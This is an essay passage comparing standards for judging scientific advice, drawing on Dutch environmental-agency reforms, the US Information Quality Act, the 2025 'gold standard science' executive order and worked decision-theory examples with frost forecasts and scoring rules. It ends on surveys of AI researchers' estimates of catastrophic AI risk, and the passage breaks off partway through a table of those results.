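Clark and Majone (1985), in *The Critical Appraisal of Scientific Inquiries with Policy Implications*, noticed that critics of policy science look for different things because they have different roles. In the dyke example, other forecasters would ask whether the sea-level data were good enough. The official who paid for the forecast would ask what it cost and whether anybody used it. Families in the lowest street would ask whether anyone had considered their situation, or whether the council had ordered the forecast to justify a decision it had already made.

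Clark and Majone grouped such questions under four criteria. Adequacy is whether the work meets the technical standards of its field, and value is whether the problem was worth studying. Effectiveness is whether the work helps people deal with the practical problem. Legitimacy is whether people have reason to accept its authority, which may come from the prestige of science or from a procedure the parties regard as fair.

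The framework has no formula for combining its standards. If the forecasters' peers approve of the work and the families reject it, the framework helps the council see that the two groups are judging different things. That is useful in an argument, but the council still has to decide whether to rely on the forecast.

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of the scientific committees that advise American regulators, Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, argued that such committees should aim for "serviceable truth". She meant knowledge that passes tests of scientific acceptability, supports a reasoned decision, and gives people exposed to a risk assurance that their interests have not been sacrificed to an impossible demand for certainty. When these requirements conflict, a committee can give up certainty but not scientific acceptability.

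In the earlier example of a chemical tested on 50 rats, a company that demanded ten more years of tests would be asking for too much certainty. An agency that declared the chemical harmful even though the treated rats had no extra tumours would fail the standard of acceptability. Between these extremes, in Jasanoff's account, advisers and officials negotiate case by case which questions belong to science and which to policy.

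"Truth" is a slightly odd word for the result. The two readings of the borderline slides, with estimates of 11% and 38% for the chance of harm, might both be acceptable and ready in time, but they can't both be right. "Serviceable estimate" would be a less memorable but more accurate description of what the committee has.

The third version comes from David Cash, William Clark (of Clark and Majone) and colleagues, in their 2003 paper *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development*. They argued that scientific information influences what people do about environmental problems only if the people involved find it credible, salient and legitimate. Credibility concerns whether the evidence is scientifically adequate, salience whether it is relevant to the decision, and legitimacy whether the process was fair and respected people's different values. The European Environment Agency's *Designing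 effective assessments* organises its discussion of participation under the same three headings.

Cash and his colleagues found that efforts to improve the credibility, salience or legitimacy of scientific information usually weaken one of the other two. For example, if a panel on groundwater invites farmers to join, farmers may regard its report as fairer while outside scientists trust it less. The researchers don't rank the three standards, but recommend organisations that communicate, translate and mediate between scientists and users to keep all three high enough.

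Cash's test explains well why people use information, but it has a serious gap as a standard of quality, because information can seem credible, salient and legitimate to everybody and still be wrong. The British government's early reassurances about mad cow disease probably did well on all three criteria until people fell ill. So the test also needs something like Clark and Majone's adequacy, judged by people who check the evidence rather than relying only on how convincing others find it.

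A scientific minimum also answers the wishful-thinking objection, but only if nobody lowers it to let a convenient result through. The person who decides whether a piece of work passes may have a stake in the answer, and a company that dislikes a finding can claim that it doesn't pass. Several government agencies have adopted quality standards, and the history of those standards bears on how often such things happen.

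### The statistician who accused his own institute

On 20 January 1999, the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an article by Hans de Kwaadsteniet, a senior statistician at RIVM, the national institute for public health and the environment. Petersen writes in *Simulation Uncertainty and the Challenge of Postnormal Science* that de Kwaadsteniet had tried for years to convince his superiors that the environmental branch relied too much on computer simulation and too little on measurement. *Trouw* also interviewed him and put the story on its front page under the headline "Environmental Institute Lies and Deceives". He complained that the institute used poorly tested models and reported their output as exact figures without stating their uncertainty.

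After Parliament debated the matter, the lower house published a letter in which the environment minister reported that RIVM's management had promised to carry out its supervisory committee's recommendations and appoint a confidential adviser for staff (Tweede Kamer, 1999). The minister said he would press the institute to print reliability margins beside the figures in its regular environmental report. He had also referred the question of how to protect whistleblowers to the interior minister.

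The argument soon spread beyond one institute. The broadcaster VPRO discussed pressure on policy researchers in general in a programme, including a tendency for reports written for the government to overstate benefits and understate costs. In 1999 RIVM had outsiders review its main models and discussed the results at a meeting on how scientists and policymakers should communicate about uncertainty.

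The most lasting response was a set of instructions for staff, *RIVM/MNP Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication* (van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues, 2003). Funtowicz and Ravetz were among its twelve authors. The guidance contains a short checklist, a longer questionnaire and a catalogue of tools for analysts. The questions start well before the calculations, with how analysts framed the problem, whom they involved and which indicators they chose. Analysts then consider whether the available knowledge is good enough, which uncertainties matter most for the conclusions, and how to report them.

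For each uncertainty, analysts record where it enters (such as the data or the model), whether they can put a probability on it, and how far value judgements affected their choices. For example, an analyst working on the first town's sea-level forecast would have to record that the range left out sinking ground, even if the effect was unknown. *Exploring the quality of evidence for complex and contested policy decisions* (Van der Sluijs et al., 2008) states the aim as advice that is relevant to the policy issue, scientifically tenable and robust under societal scrutiny, which is close to Cash's three criteria.

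Petersen, Cath and colleagues (2011), in *Post-Normal Science in Practice at the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency*, write that the agency then embarked "unwittingly" on a move from a technocratic model of advice to post-normal science. In 2007 the agency, formerly the environmental branch, added guidance on involving stakeholders. Petersen and colleagues also describe paradoxes in the agency's practice, and they considered the new approach to be still at an early stage. Three years later, the announcement of the revised *Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication* (2014) referred to "a decade of fruitful use".

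These accounts show that an agency can adopt much of the post-normal programme and keep it going for more than ten years. They are weaker evidence that its advice improved, because Petersen and van der Sluijs helped write the guidance they were describing. Nobody seems to have compared the accuracy of the agency's figures before and after 2003, or with the accuracy of figures from a similar agency without such guidance.

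The remedy also did not fully match the complaint. De Kwaadsteniet wanted more measurement, which would have let the institute check whether its models were right. An analyst can follow the guidance perfectly by reporting that a model is poorly tested, without testing it further. Readers still benefit from knowing this, and the outside review of the models partly addressed the original complaint.

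### Uncertainty as ammunition

Publishing margins of uncertainty gives opponents something new to argue about. The Dutch statistician Goedhart (2019) describes a dispute in which the critic Jaap Hanekamp and his colleagues argued that scientists had badly understated the uncertainty in research on ammonia from manure. Goedhart and a colleague recalculated the uncertainty with another method and got confidence intervals a third as wide. Hanekamp's side replied that the two methods merely estimated the uncertainty differently, each with strengths and shortcomings. In February 2019 Hanekamp briefed members of parliament on his objections to RIVM's national network for measuring air quality.

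Tripling the margin of error can change the conclusion in a dispute like this. Suppose a new way of spreading manure appears to cut ammonia emissions by 40%. The method clearly works if the margin is 20 percentage points either way, but it might increase emissions if the margin is 60. At most one of these margins can be right, because a 95% interval is supposed to contain the actual value about 95% of the time, and intervals of such different widths can't both do that. Goedhart was a party to the dispute, so his account alone doesn't establish who was right. But the episode fits the worry that critics can use a standard of openness about uncertainty against the people who follow it.

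Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli describe this danger in general terms, writing that people who want a policy play down the uncertainty and people who want to stop it play the uncertainty up, as tobacco companies did over the health effects of smoking. They nevertheless recommend post-normal methods to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, which began as a nuclear laboratory. In 2002 its stated mission was to provide "customer-driven" support, and by 2013 it was to provide independent, evidence-based support for policy. Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli think the centre still follows the old model in which experts speak truth to politicians, with hardly any public involvement. They want its staff to question how officials frame a problem before answering it, and to be humbler about what science can settle.

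The proposal might help if controversy mostly comes from experts answering the wrong question. It would do less against a company determined to delay a rule, because such a company will willingly discuss uncertainty for as long as it can. Keeping quiet about uncertainty doesn't solve this problem either. RIVM published exact figures before 1999, which led to a front-page accusation of lying.

### Challenges under the Information Quality Act

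The US Congress passed the Information Quality Act in 2000 as a short section of a spending bill, with no hearings or debate. The Act requires federal agencies to have guidelines for "ensuring and maximizing" the quality of the information they publish, and allows affected people to ask an agency to correct that information.

In its general guidelines of 2002, the White House budget office (OMB) defined quality as utility, objectivity and integrity. Utility means usefulness to the intended users, including the public. Objectivity means that the information is presented fairly and is itself accurate, reliable and unbiased. Integrity means protection against unauthorised changes to the data. Agencies can generally presume that data are objective if independent peer reviewers have examined them (Congressional Research Service, 2004).

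The Information Quality Act sets a combined standard that includes accuracy. It covers little of what Cash means by legitimacy, apart from the right to complain. OMB's *Information Quality Act of 2000*, which summarizes twenty years of the complaint process, describes the process as a way to challenge the technical information behind a policy, not to debate the policy itself. In practice, few people challenge technical information unless they care about the policy.

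Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has counted the correction requests twice. GAO's *Information Quality Act* (2006) covers the first two years. Nearly all of the more than 24,600 requests in the first year concerned flood insurance maps, which the Federal Emergency Management Agency soon went back to correcting by an older procedure, so the useful figures are for the 80 substantive requests. GAO's *Information Quality Act* (2015) covers the 87 requests on agency websites for 2010 to 2014, a few of which concerned typing errors and similar slips.

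| | 2003–04 (substantive requests) | 2010–14 (all posted requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses, trade groups and other profit-oriented bodies | 44 | 13 businesses, plus an unknown share of the next row |
| Advocacy and nonprofit groups | 22 | 50, including trade associations |
| Private citizens | 10 | 16 |
| Government bodies | 4 | 6 |
| Unknown | 0 | 2 |
| No change | 48 | 59 |
| Full or partial change | 22 | 26 |
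| Still pending when GAO reported | 10 | 2 |

Businesses made 55% of the requests in the early years. The later figures don't show whether they remained the largest users, because GAO put trade associations and advocacy groups in one category. That category includes both an association of oil and gas companies and a bicycling club. According to OMB, no professional society made a request between 2019 and 2023. These societies represent people who care about the quality of science for its own sake, so their absence suggests that the process mainly attracts people with an interest in a particular result.

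Agencies changed something in about 31% of the cases they had decided in each period. This overstates the challengers' success, since "partial" changes in the later period usually clarified the wording without changing the underlying data. Appeals rarely led to a change. In the first period, 8 of 39 did, including 4 of the 25 from business and 3 of the 7 from private citizens. In the second, none of the 19 had succeeded by the time GAO reported, although 2 were still open.

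One reading of these numbers is that the Act gave industry a way to fight regulation and the agencies mostly resisted. Guimarães Pereira and Saltelli cite the epidemiologist David Michaels for the view that industry fought to amplify uncertainty under the Act so that regulators would not impose stricter standards. A request from 2010 is consistent with this reading. A trade association disputed the data in public service advertisements about preventing lead poisoning in children and asked two agencies to withdraw their support. The agencies took eighteen months to reply and refused.

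Critics on the other side think the agencies ignore good complaints. Bakst (2020) argues that the Act has fallen short of its potential, largely because agencies have too much discretion and too little accountability. *Petition for Rulemaking on Enforcement of the Information Quality Act* (2020), by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns against regulation, accuses two agencies of not complying with OMB's instructions on handling requests. OMB had conceded that agencies often extend their own deadlines. In one case that GAO describes, a private citizen challenged the evidence for the rule that made airline pilots stop flying at 60 and was still waiting for a final answer three and a half years later.

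The 31% rate doesn't show which of these readings is right, because GAO recorded how the requests ended but not whether the agencies had decided them correctly. Agencies that rejected two thirds of the requests may have been generous if most were groundless, but were stubborn if most were justified. To find out, somebody independent would have to take a sample of the requests and check who was right about the lead, the pilots and so on.

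At least some challenges have improved the science. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), an advocacy group for government staff, usually files complaints on behalf of federal scientists to make agencies confront problems with their methods, according to its *Data Quality in Federal Materials and Research*. In 2004 PEER and Andrew Eller, a biologist at the Fish and Wildlife Service, challenged the information that the service used to protect the Florida panther. They argued that the service had judged which land panthers need mainly from where the animals rest during the day, although panthers are most active at night. The service acknowledged errors the following year. The complaint was about fitness for purpose, since the daytime records may have been accurate but were unfit for that use. It was also about truth, because the service had drawn a false conclusion about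 where panthers live.

Agencies received about 17 requests a year from 2010 to 2014, a low number for a law covering the whole federal government. A former head of the OMB office in charge of the process told GAO that the Act lost most of its momentum when federal courts held that they could not review agencies' decisions under it. If he was right, the wording of the standard mattered less than who could enforce it, because a company that can only ask an agency to reconsider has much less leverage than one that can take the agency to court.

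A low count of requests doesn't prove that the Act did little harm. Agencies didn't track what the requests cost them, and GAO found that answering one could take from a month to more than two years and involve many kinds of staff. GAO also warned that a request filed before an agency starts work on a rule could affect whether or when that work begins. The count also leaves out what officials do to avoid complaints, which could be harmful, such as softening a fact sheet, or helpful, such as checking the figures more carefully.

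### The order on "gold standard science"

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that put agencies' political leaders in charge of enforcing its scientific standards. The order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (White House), aims to ensure that federal decisions rest on "the most credible, reliable, and impartial scientific evidence available". The accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (White House, 2025), describes such science as reproducible, transparent, falsifiable, clear about errors and uncertainties, sceptical of its assumptions, and free from conflicts of interest. It is also collaborative and interdisciplinary, undergoes unbiased peer review, and values negative results.

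Few scientists would object to this list, and Funtowicz and Ravetz could endorse much of it. Some items, such as reproducibility, need care in policy work. Nobody can reproduce the Dutch storm surge of 1953, although other researchers can repeat the calculations about it. In *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), FABBS, a federation of associations in the behavioural and brain sciences, disputes the order's premise that confidence in scientists had fallen significantly over five years. It cites Pew surveys showing that trust was below its pre-pandemic level but had recently risen. This complicates the order's account but has little bearing on whether the science was good.

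The main dispute is over who applies the list. Under the order, each agency head designates a senior appointee to oversee complaints that employees have violated it. The agency can then correct the scientific information and refer the employees for discipline. Critics fear that a political appointee could use this power to overrule or punish scientists with inconvenient findings and describe the decision as quality control.

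Under one provision, agencies are not supposed to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" assumptions and scenarios unless the law requires it or they are otherwise pertinent. Likelihood is a factual question, but whether a scenario is overly precautionary depends on which mistake someone would rather risk. Under such a rule, an appointee who wanted a cheaper dyke could, without lying, dismiss an unlikely but disastrous rise in sea level as overly precautionary, and he would be making a value judgement in the name of scientific quality.

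Supporters reply that the order protects dissent. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis* quotes the order's instruction to agency heads to encourage an open exchange of ideas and protect employees from efforts to suppress alternative scientific opinions. The institute regards the order as an overdue response to the many published findings that other researchers have failed to reproduce. A supporter could also argue that scientists shouldn't be the only judges of their colleagues, and that an appointee at least answers to an elected president.

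This last argument works for decisions about how much risk to accept, but winning an election doesn't qualify anyone to settle factual questions, such as how many rats had tumours. The order also doesn't resolve Bakst's complaint that agencies have too much discretion in judging their own information. Answering it would require a judge with no stake in the result, but the order gives authority to the agency's political leadership, which may have promised a particular policy.

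According to WashU Libraries' *Federal Agencies Respond to “Gold Standard Science” Executive Order*, nine agencies and departments began carrying out the order by releasing plans that largely reinforced their existing policies. The National Science Foundation, for example, planned to work with researchers on norms for sharing null or negative results. The American Institute of Physics quoted Ian Banks of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who welcomed the attention to scientific culture. It also quoted a critic, Zaringhalam, who thought the agencies' reports counted against the idea that science needed sweeping changes.

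A year after the signing, Barbati-Dajches (2026) judged the order much more harshly in *A Not So Happy Anniversary*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. She argued that the order and the actions that followed it had weakened the policies that let federal scientists work independently and speak honestly about their work. Her argument is compatible with the mild plans, because an agency can keep its research methods while removing protections for the scientists who use them. But the plans only describe intentions, and she is a committed opponent of the order.

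Better evidence would be a public list of complaints under the 2025 order, showing who made each one, who decided it and which findings changed as a result. The Information Quality Act has had something like this since 2004, when OMB told agencies to post every request and reply online. Those records are incomplete, but GAO used them to find that most challenges failed. If appointees' corrections under the order were equally public, scientists outside the government could check whether a revised finding was closer to the truth than the original.

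## Whether a less accurate estimate can be better for a decision

A correction can make an agency's estimate more accurate and still lead someone to make a worse decision. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, shows when this can happen because it assigns a loss to each mistake.

### The decision threshold

Doswell and Brooks's *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* mentions growers who can spray their fruit trees with water when frost threatens. Suppose spraying costs a grower C, whether or not the frost comes, and she loses fruit worth L if there is a frost and she hasn't sprayed. When the probability of frost is p, not spraying costs her pL on average, so she should spray if pL is greater than C. This means her decision threshold is a frost probability of C/L. If the fruit is worth 100 and spraying costs 7, she should spray whenever the chance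 of frost is above 7%.

The rule assumes that spraying saves all the fruit. If it saves only some, L is the value of what it saves. The rule also gives every unit of money equal weight, so a grower who would go bankrupt after one bad night should spray at a lower probability than the rule gives.

Levinstein (2017) gives a slightly more general case in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*. Alice is 2 units worse off if she carries an umbrella on a dry day, and 3 units worse off if she lacks one on a wet day, so she should carry one when the chance of rain is above 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. The same calculation can be reversed to work out from a threshold how bad someone considers one error relative to the other. The regulator who would ban a dye from sweets above a 20% chance of harm was treating a harmful dye on sale as four times as bad as a needless ban. Her colleague, with his 60% threshold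 for aircraft coatings, was treating a needless ban as one and a half times as bad as a harmful coating.

A probability served the two regulators better than a plain verdict would have, and it also serves most users of weather forecasts better. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a page from the US weather agency, compares a single model run with an ensemble of runs. The single run gives only a yes or a no, while the ensemble gives a probability. Even one day ahead, most users could get more value from the ensemble, except those whose possible losses were between about two and five times their costs.

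### Two frost forecasters

Suppose half the nights in a season are cloudy and half are clear. Frost comes on 5% of the cloudy nights and 50% of the clear ones. Forecaster A gives a 1% chance of frost on cloudy nights and 50% on clear nights. Forecaster B gives 10% and 60%.

A is more accurate by the usual measure, the mean squared error against the true frequencies. Her errors are 4 percentage points and zero, which gives (0.04² + 0²)/2 = 0.0008. B's errors are 5 and 10 points, which gives (0.05² + 0.10²)/2 = 0.00625, nearly eight times as large.

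If spraying costs 2, the threshold is 2%. A grower who follows A doesn't spray on cloudy nights, which costs her 5 on average, and pays 2 to spray on clear nights, so her average cost is 3.5. A grower who follows B sprays every night and pays 2. If spraying costs 7, the grower who follows A still doesn't spray on cloudy nights, which is now the right choice, and her average cost is (5 + 7)/2 = 6. The grower who follows B still sprays every night and pays 7.

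| What the grower follows | Cloudy nights | Clear nights | Average expense if C = 2 | Average expense if C = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frequencies | 5% | 50% | 2 | 6 |
| Forecaster A | 1% | 50% | 3.5 | 6 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 60% | 2 | 7 |
| No forecast | – | – | 2 | 7 |

So the less accurate forecast can be better for a decision, but the last row makes this less impressive. Frost comes on 27.5% of nights, so a grower who knew only that would spray every night at either price. The Australian research centre CAWCR measures a forecast's value against this baseline, the cheaper of always acting and never acting. By that standard, B's forecasts are worth nothing at either price. B beats A at a cost of 2 only because exaggerating a small risk happens to keep its forecast above the very low threshold for spraying.

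No other probabilities can give the grower a lower average cost than the true frequencies, whatever the values of C and L. On each kind of night she chooses between two average costs, C and pL, and if she knows p she can always pick the smaller. With a wrong probability, she can at best make the same choice.

At many spraying costs, the errors don't change the decision. If spraying costs 20, A and B both lead the grower to spray on clear nights only, as the true frequencies would, so she has no reason to pay for a better forecast. Weil, a management consultant who built models for companies, used this kind of reasoning against fixed standards of accuracy in *What is an Adequate Model?* (1983). He thought that beyond some point better information isn't worth its price. He still wanted models to match the historical record, partly because such models are more likely to be correct. But he also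 called high-level decision-makers the most important judges of a model, which would favour the mayor with the cheap dyke.

### Murphy's "quality" and "value"

In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is agreement between the forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. Quality is agreement between forecasts and later observations. Value is the benefit decision-makers get from using the forecasts.

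Murphy uses "quality" to mean something close to accuracy, while Funtowicz and Ravetz use it to mean something closer to what Murphy calls "value". A meteorologist and a post-normal scientist who agreed to judge a forecast by its quality could therefore look at different things and reach opposite verdicts.

Murphy reported that a forecast's value doesn't rise linearly with its quality, and may even fall as quality rises if people measure only one aspect of quality. In Doswell and Brooks's example, a forecaster catches a larger share of frosts just by predicting frost more often. She becomes more accurate by that measure, but a grower for whom false alarms are expensive is worse off. Still, Doswell and Brooks think it unlikely that most users would benefit if forecasts became less accurate by any reasonable measure.

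A forecast's value also depends on things forecasters don't control. A hailstorm can ruin a crop, but a farmer with less than an hour's warning can do very little to protect it. He can buy insurance, but to decide on that he needs to know how common hail is in his district, not whether it will hail tonight. In an example from ECMWF, the European weather centre, a skilful model's forecasts of four temperature events were no use to anyone whose threshold for acting was above about 60%. For people with thresholds under 10%, only the forecasts of the larger anomalies had value.

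Consistency matters when forecasters try to be helpful. The Weather Channel has admitted to exaggerating small chances of rain, so that 5% might appear as 20%. This may help viewers who tend to ignore small risks, but anyone who trusts the figure and cancels picnics when the chance of rain is above 10% will cancel needlessly. An engineer who secretly understates a bridge's strength by a third commits the same fault.

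The case for adjusting a warning to its audience is stronger when the forecaster can only warn or stay silent. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, show that if a fixed share of people obey warnings, the forecaster should warn whenever the probability is above C/L. They then assume that false alarms make people less likely to obey. In the simplest version, a forecaster who warns only above 60% gets 60% of people to obey, one who warns above 10% gets 10%, and all probabilities of the event are equally common. For people whose C/L is 10%, the best warning threshold is then about 59%. Real audiences are probably less sensitive to false alarms than this, but setting the threshold above C/L still seems right. The forecaster still needs an accurate probability to know when it has passed 59%.

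### What a score for accuracy rewards

Mean squared error isn't the only way to measure accuracy, and some natural alternatives are bad. Levinstein imagines drawing a ball at random from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. The sensible probability for each colour is 1/3. Suppose we score a forecast by adding up its distances from the outcome, so that a lower score is better. The sensible forecast scores 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, but an absurd forecast that gives every colour a probability of zero scores 1. Squaring the distances before adding them solves the problem, since the sensible forecast then scores 2/3 and the absurd one still scores 1.

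A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both proper. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

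Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, connected proper scores with decisions. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) presents the result as follows. Technicalities aside, every proper score is an average of the losses that people with different thresholds would suffer if they followed the forecasts, and proper scores differ only in how much weight they give to each threshold. Conversely, according to *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014), virtually any decision problem gives rise to a proper score.

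We can check this with the frost forecasters. The next table gives the extra expense per night, compared with a grower who knows the true frequencies, for each possible cost of spraying.

| Cost of spraying (C) | Extra expense with A | Extra expense with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | (5 − C)/2 | 0 |
| 5 to 10 | 0 | (C − 5)/2 |
| 50 to 60 | 0 | (C − 50)/2 |
| Any other cost up to 100 | 0 | 0 |

If every cost from 0 to 100 is equally likely, the extra expense averages 0.04 with A and 0.3125 with B. These figures are exactly 50 times the two mean squared errors. Mean squared error therefore measures how useful a forecast is to a population of growers spread evenly over every threshold. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) contains a short proof that weighting all thresholds equally always produces the Brier score.

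Real users' thresholds may not be spread evenly. The logarithmic score gives a threshold c a weight proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)), so a threshold of 2% counts nearly thirteen times as much as one of 50%. This favours B, whose cloudy-night forecasts are harmless to growers with very low thresholds. B's expected shortfall from the true frequencies is 0.019 and A's is 0.021, so B is more accurate by the logarithmic score. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) makes the same point about methods for combining several probabilities, which the two scores can also rank differently.

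Dimitriadis and colleagues found such a reversal in forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But its logarithmic score was infinitely bad, which happens only when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then occurs. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who objected that the logarithmic score makes this "an unforgivable sin" and called that value judgement unacceptable.

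Whether a forecasting error is unacceptable depends on what people will do with the forecast. Levinstein thinks the right rule for scoring the accuracy of a person's estimates reflects the decisions she expects to face. For instance, he will pay much more for insurance if the chance that his house will burn down is 1% rather than 0.01%, so errors at that level should count heavily. The difference between one in a million and one in ten million would not change what he does. Neither of the two standard scoring rules fits his decisions exactly.

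### When one source is better for everyone

Sometimes the purpose makes no difference to the ranking. In the solar flare comparison, the American forecasts did better than the Korean ones at every threshold. They therefore score better on every proper score, and the Korean forecasts would not have been the better choice for any use.

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) studied when one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every decision. This is true whenever someone could imitate the second source by adding random noise to the first. For example, a laboratory that reads every slide correctly is at least as good for any regulator as one that gets a random tenth of them wrong. Blackwell also proved the converse for problems with two possible states, such as frost and no frost. If one source is at least as good for every decision in such a problem, the other is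 equivalent to a noisier version of it.

His comparison assumes that users know what each report means. On that assumption A and B are equally good, because each only distinguishes cloudy nights from clear ones. A grower with long records would notice that frost comes on 5% of nights both when A's forecast is 1% and when B's is 10%. She would read both forecasts as 5% and spend 2 or 6, depending on the price of spraying. In a more extreme example from Doswell and Brooks, a forecaster is always wrong, and an intelligent user prepares for the opposite of each forecast.

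An inaccurate forecast can therefore be perfectly useful if its users know how it errs. Learning that takes a long record. After 20 cloudy nights there is still a 36% chance that none has brought frost, in which case A's 1% looks accurate. *What is the true value of forecasts?* models users who learn from experience how far to rely on a forecast, and finds that they get less value from it than users who understand its performance perfectly. A council that builds one dyke a century gets almost no experience, so it has to rely on the stated number. The accuracy of that number therefore matters far more for long-range policy work than Blackwell's comparison implies.

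Sometimes neither of two sources is better for every user, even when everyone understands both. Suppose half of a country's old bridges are unsafe, an unsafe bridge left alone causes a loss of 100, and a repair costs C. One inspection method never condemns a sound bridge but misses half the unsafe ones. A second method catches every unsafe bridge but also condemns half the sound ones. Assume engineers repair a bridge whenever its inspection result makes that cheaper on average. If a repair costs 20, the average expense per bridge is 20 with the first method and 15 with the second. If a repair costs 80, the figures are 45 and 50. The choice of method therefore depends on which error costs more. Both methods have a Brier score of 0.167 when engineers turn the results into correct probabilities, so they are equally accurate by that measure. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*,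 showed that with two possible states, comparisons of this sort can be reduced to comparing the two kinds of error.

### When nobody can defend a probability

All these results assume that there is a probability to get right. Levinstein, for example, assumes that a person's beliefs amount to one definite set of probabilities, and leaves open what happens if they don't. In many of the cases that interest Funtowicz and Ravetz, experts could honestly defend only a range of probabilities.

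A range is often enough to make a decision. If protection costs 7 and the possible loss is 100, people should buy protection when the probability of loss is above 7%. A range of 10% to 40% means that they should buy it, and a range of 1% to 5% means that they shouldn't. An analyst only has to check whether the range crosses the threshold. She can also vary the size of the loss, since people may value it differently. If some put it at 50 and others at 200, their thresholds run from 14% down to 3.5%. A range of 15% to 40% is above all of them, so people can agree to act even if they disagree about how likely the loss is and how bad it would be. A policy is robust when it remains the best choice across all the probabilities and values tested. The first town's dyke passed a test of this kind, but Nordhaus's recommended cut in emissions would have failed one.

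Suppose protection costs 15 and prevents a loss of 100, so it is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 15%. If the estimated range runs from 1% to 20%, a council needs a further rule to decide, and sensible rules can disagree. A cautious council might compare the worst average expenses, which are 15 with protection and 20 without it, and buy. Another might compare the largest possible regrets. If it buys protection and the chance was really 1%, it has spent 14 too much. If it doesn't buy and the chance was really 20%, it has lost only 5 too much, so it doesn't buy. Further study of the hazard can't settle which rule to use. The regret rule also gives the same result as using the midpoint of the range, 10.5%, as the probability, so whoever chose the two ends has a lot of influence over the decision.

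Looking for another option is often better. If full protection again costs 7, and a partial measure costs 2 and halves the loss, the partial measure's average expense over the same range runs from 2.5 at a 1% chance to 12 at a 20% chance. The largest regret is 5 with the partial measure, 6 with full protection and 13 with none. The partial measure isn't the cheapest choice at either end of the range, but it is never very bad, and it may be easier to extend later than full protection would be to undo.

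This approach asks far less of experts than a request for a single number does, but they can still be wrong. If the chance is actually 30%, the partial measure costs 17 on average and full protection still costs 7. Experts can guard against this by widening the range, but a very wide range may not settle the decision, as with a fully hedged report on the rat test.

### What each side can claim

Someone who prefers the quality standard can claim that the more accurate of two wrong estimates is sometimes worse to act on, which matters because nearly all policy estimates are somewhat wrong. She can also claim that choosing a measure of accuracy means deciding whose mistakes count most. But she can't claim that B understood frost better than A, and she needed the true frequencies to know that B's exaggeration was harmless at one price and wasteful at another.

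Someone who prefers truth as the standard can argue that people who act sensibly on a probability never have reason to want a wrong one, whatever their purpose. Under any proper score, however it is weighted, no wrong probability has a better expected score than the right one. But they must accept that a forecaster with a single client may know that an error doesn't matter to that client, and may be right to stop trying to correct it.

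Fitness for purpose and accuracy become more similar standards as the number of users grows. For one grower at one price, a forecast is fit for purpose if it falls on the right side of one threshold. An agency that publishes an estimate has readers with many different thresholds, most of which it will never learn. If it judges its estimate by the average loss to all of them, it is using a proper score, so it is measuring accuracy. The weight given to each threshold still matters, especially when the possible loss is enormous and thresholds are therefore tiny. For growers with cheap sprayers, for example, A's only mistake, giving 1% when the correct figure was 5%, was worse than any of B's.

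## AI risk estimates judged as true or false

The best-known estimates of the risk from AI come from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in autumn 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. In one part, 1,321 researchers estimated how likely "future AI advances" were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures.

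In 2100 a council can check whether the sea rose by less than a metre, but it is less clear what anyone could check to test a 5% estimate of AI risk, or even what the estimate means.

### What the estimates assert

The survey question combined extinction with "disempowerment" and left respondents to interpret the second term. Someone who expects machines to make all the important decisions but treat people kindly has to decide whether that counts. The question also had no time limit, so an answer of 5% covers the entire future.

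Grace and colleagues gave other respondents slightly different versions of the question. One asked only about the next 100 years, and its median was also 5%. Another asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%, with a mean of 19.4%. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause such a disaster, since a government could also use a perfectly obedient system to design a virus. It therefore can't be more likely than AI causing the disaster in any way at all. The gap between the two groups' means is too large to be easily explained by chance, so we can tell before the outcome is known that at least one group was wrong on average.

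Other studies differ more. The next round of the survey took place in December 2024, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports its results. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) and subject experts answered questions about extinction alone. The blogger titotal quotes their answers in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) adapted the 2023 question for the audience of a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. They told people to assume that outsiders would largely leave the AI companies alone.

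| Source | Who answered | Harm | Time limit | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same | 100 years | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | None | 10% |
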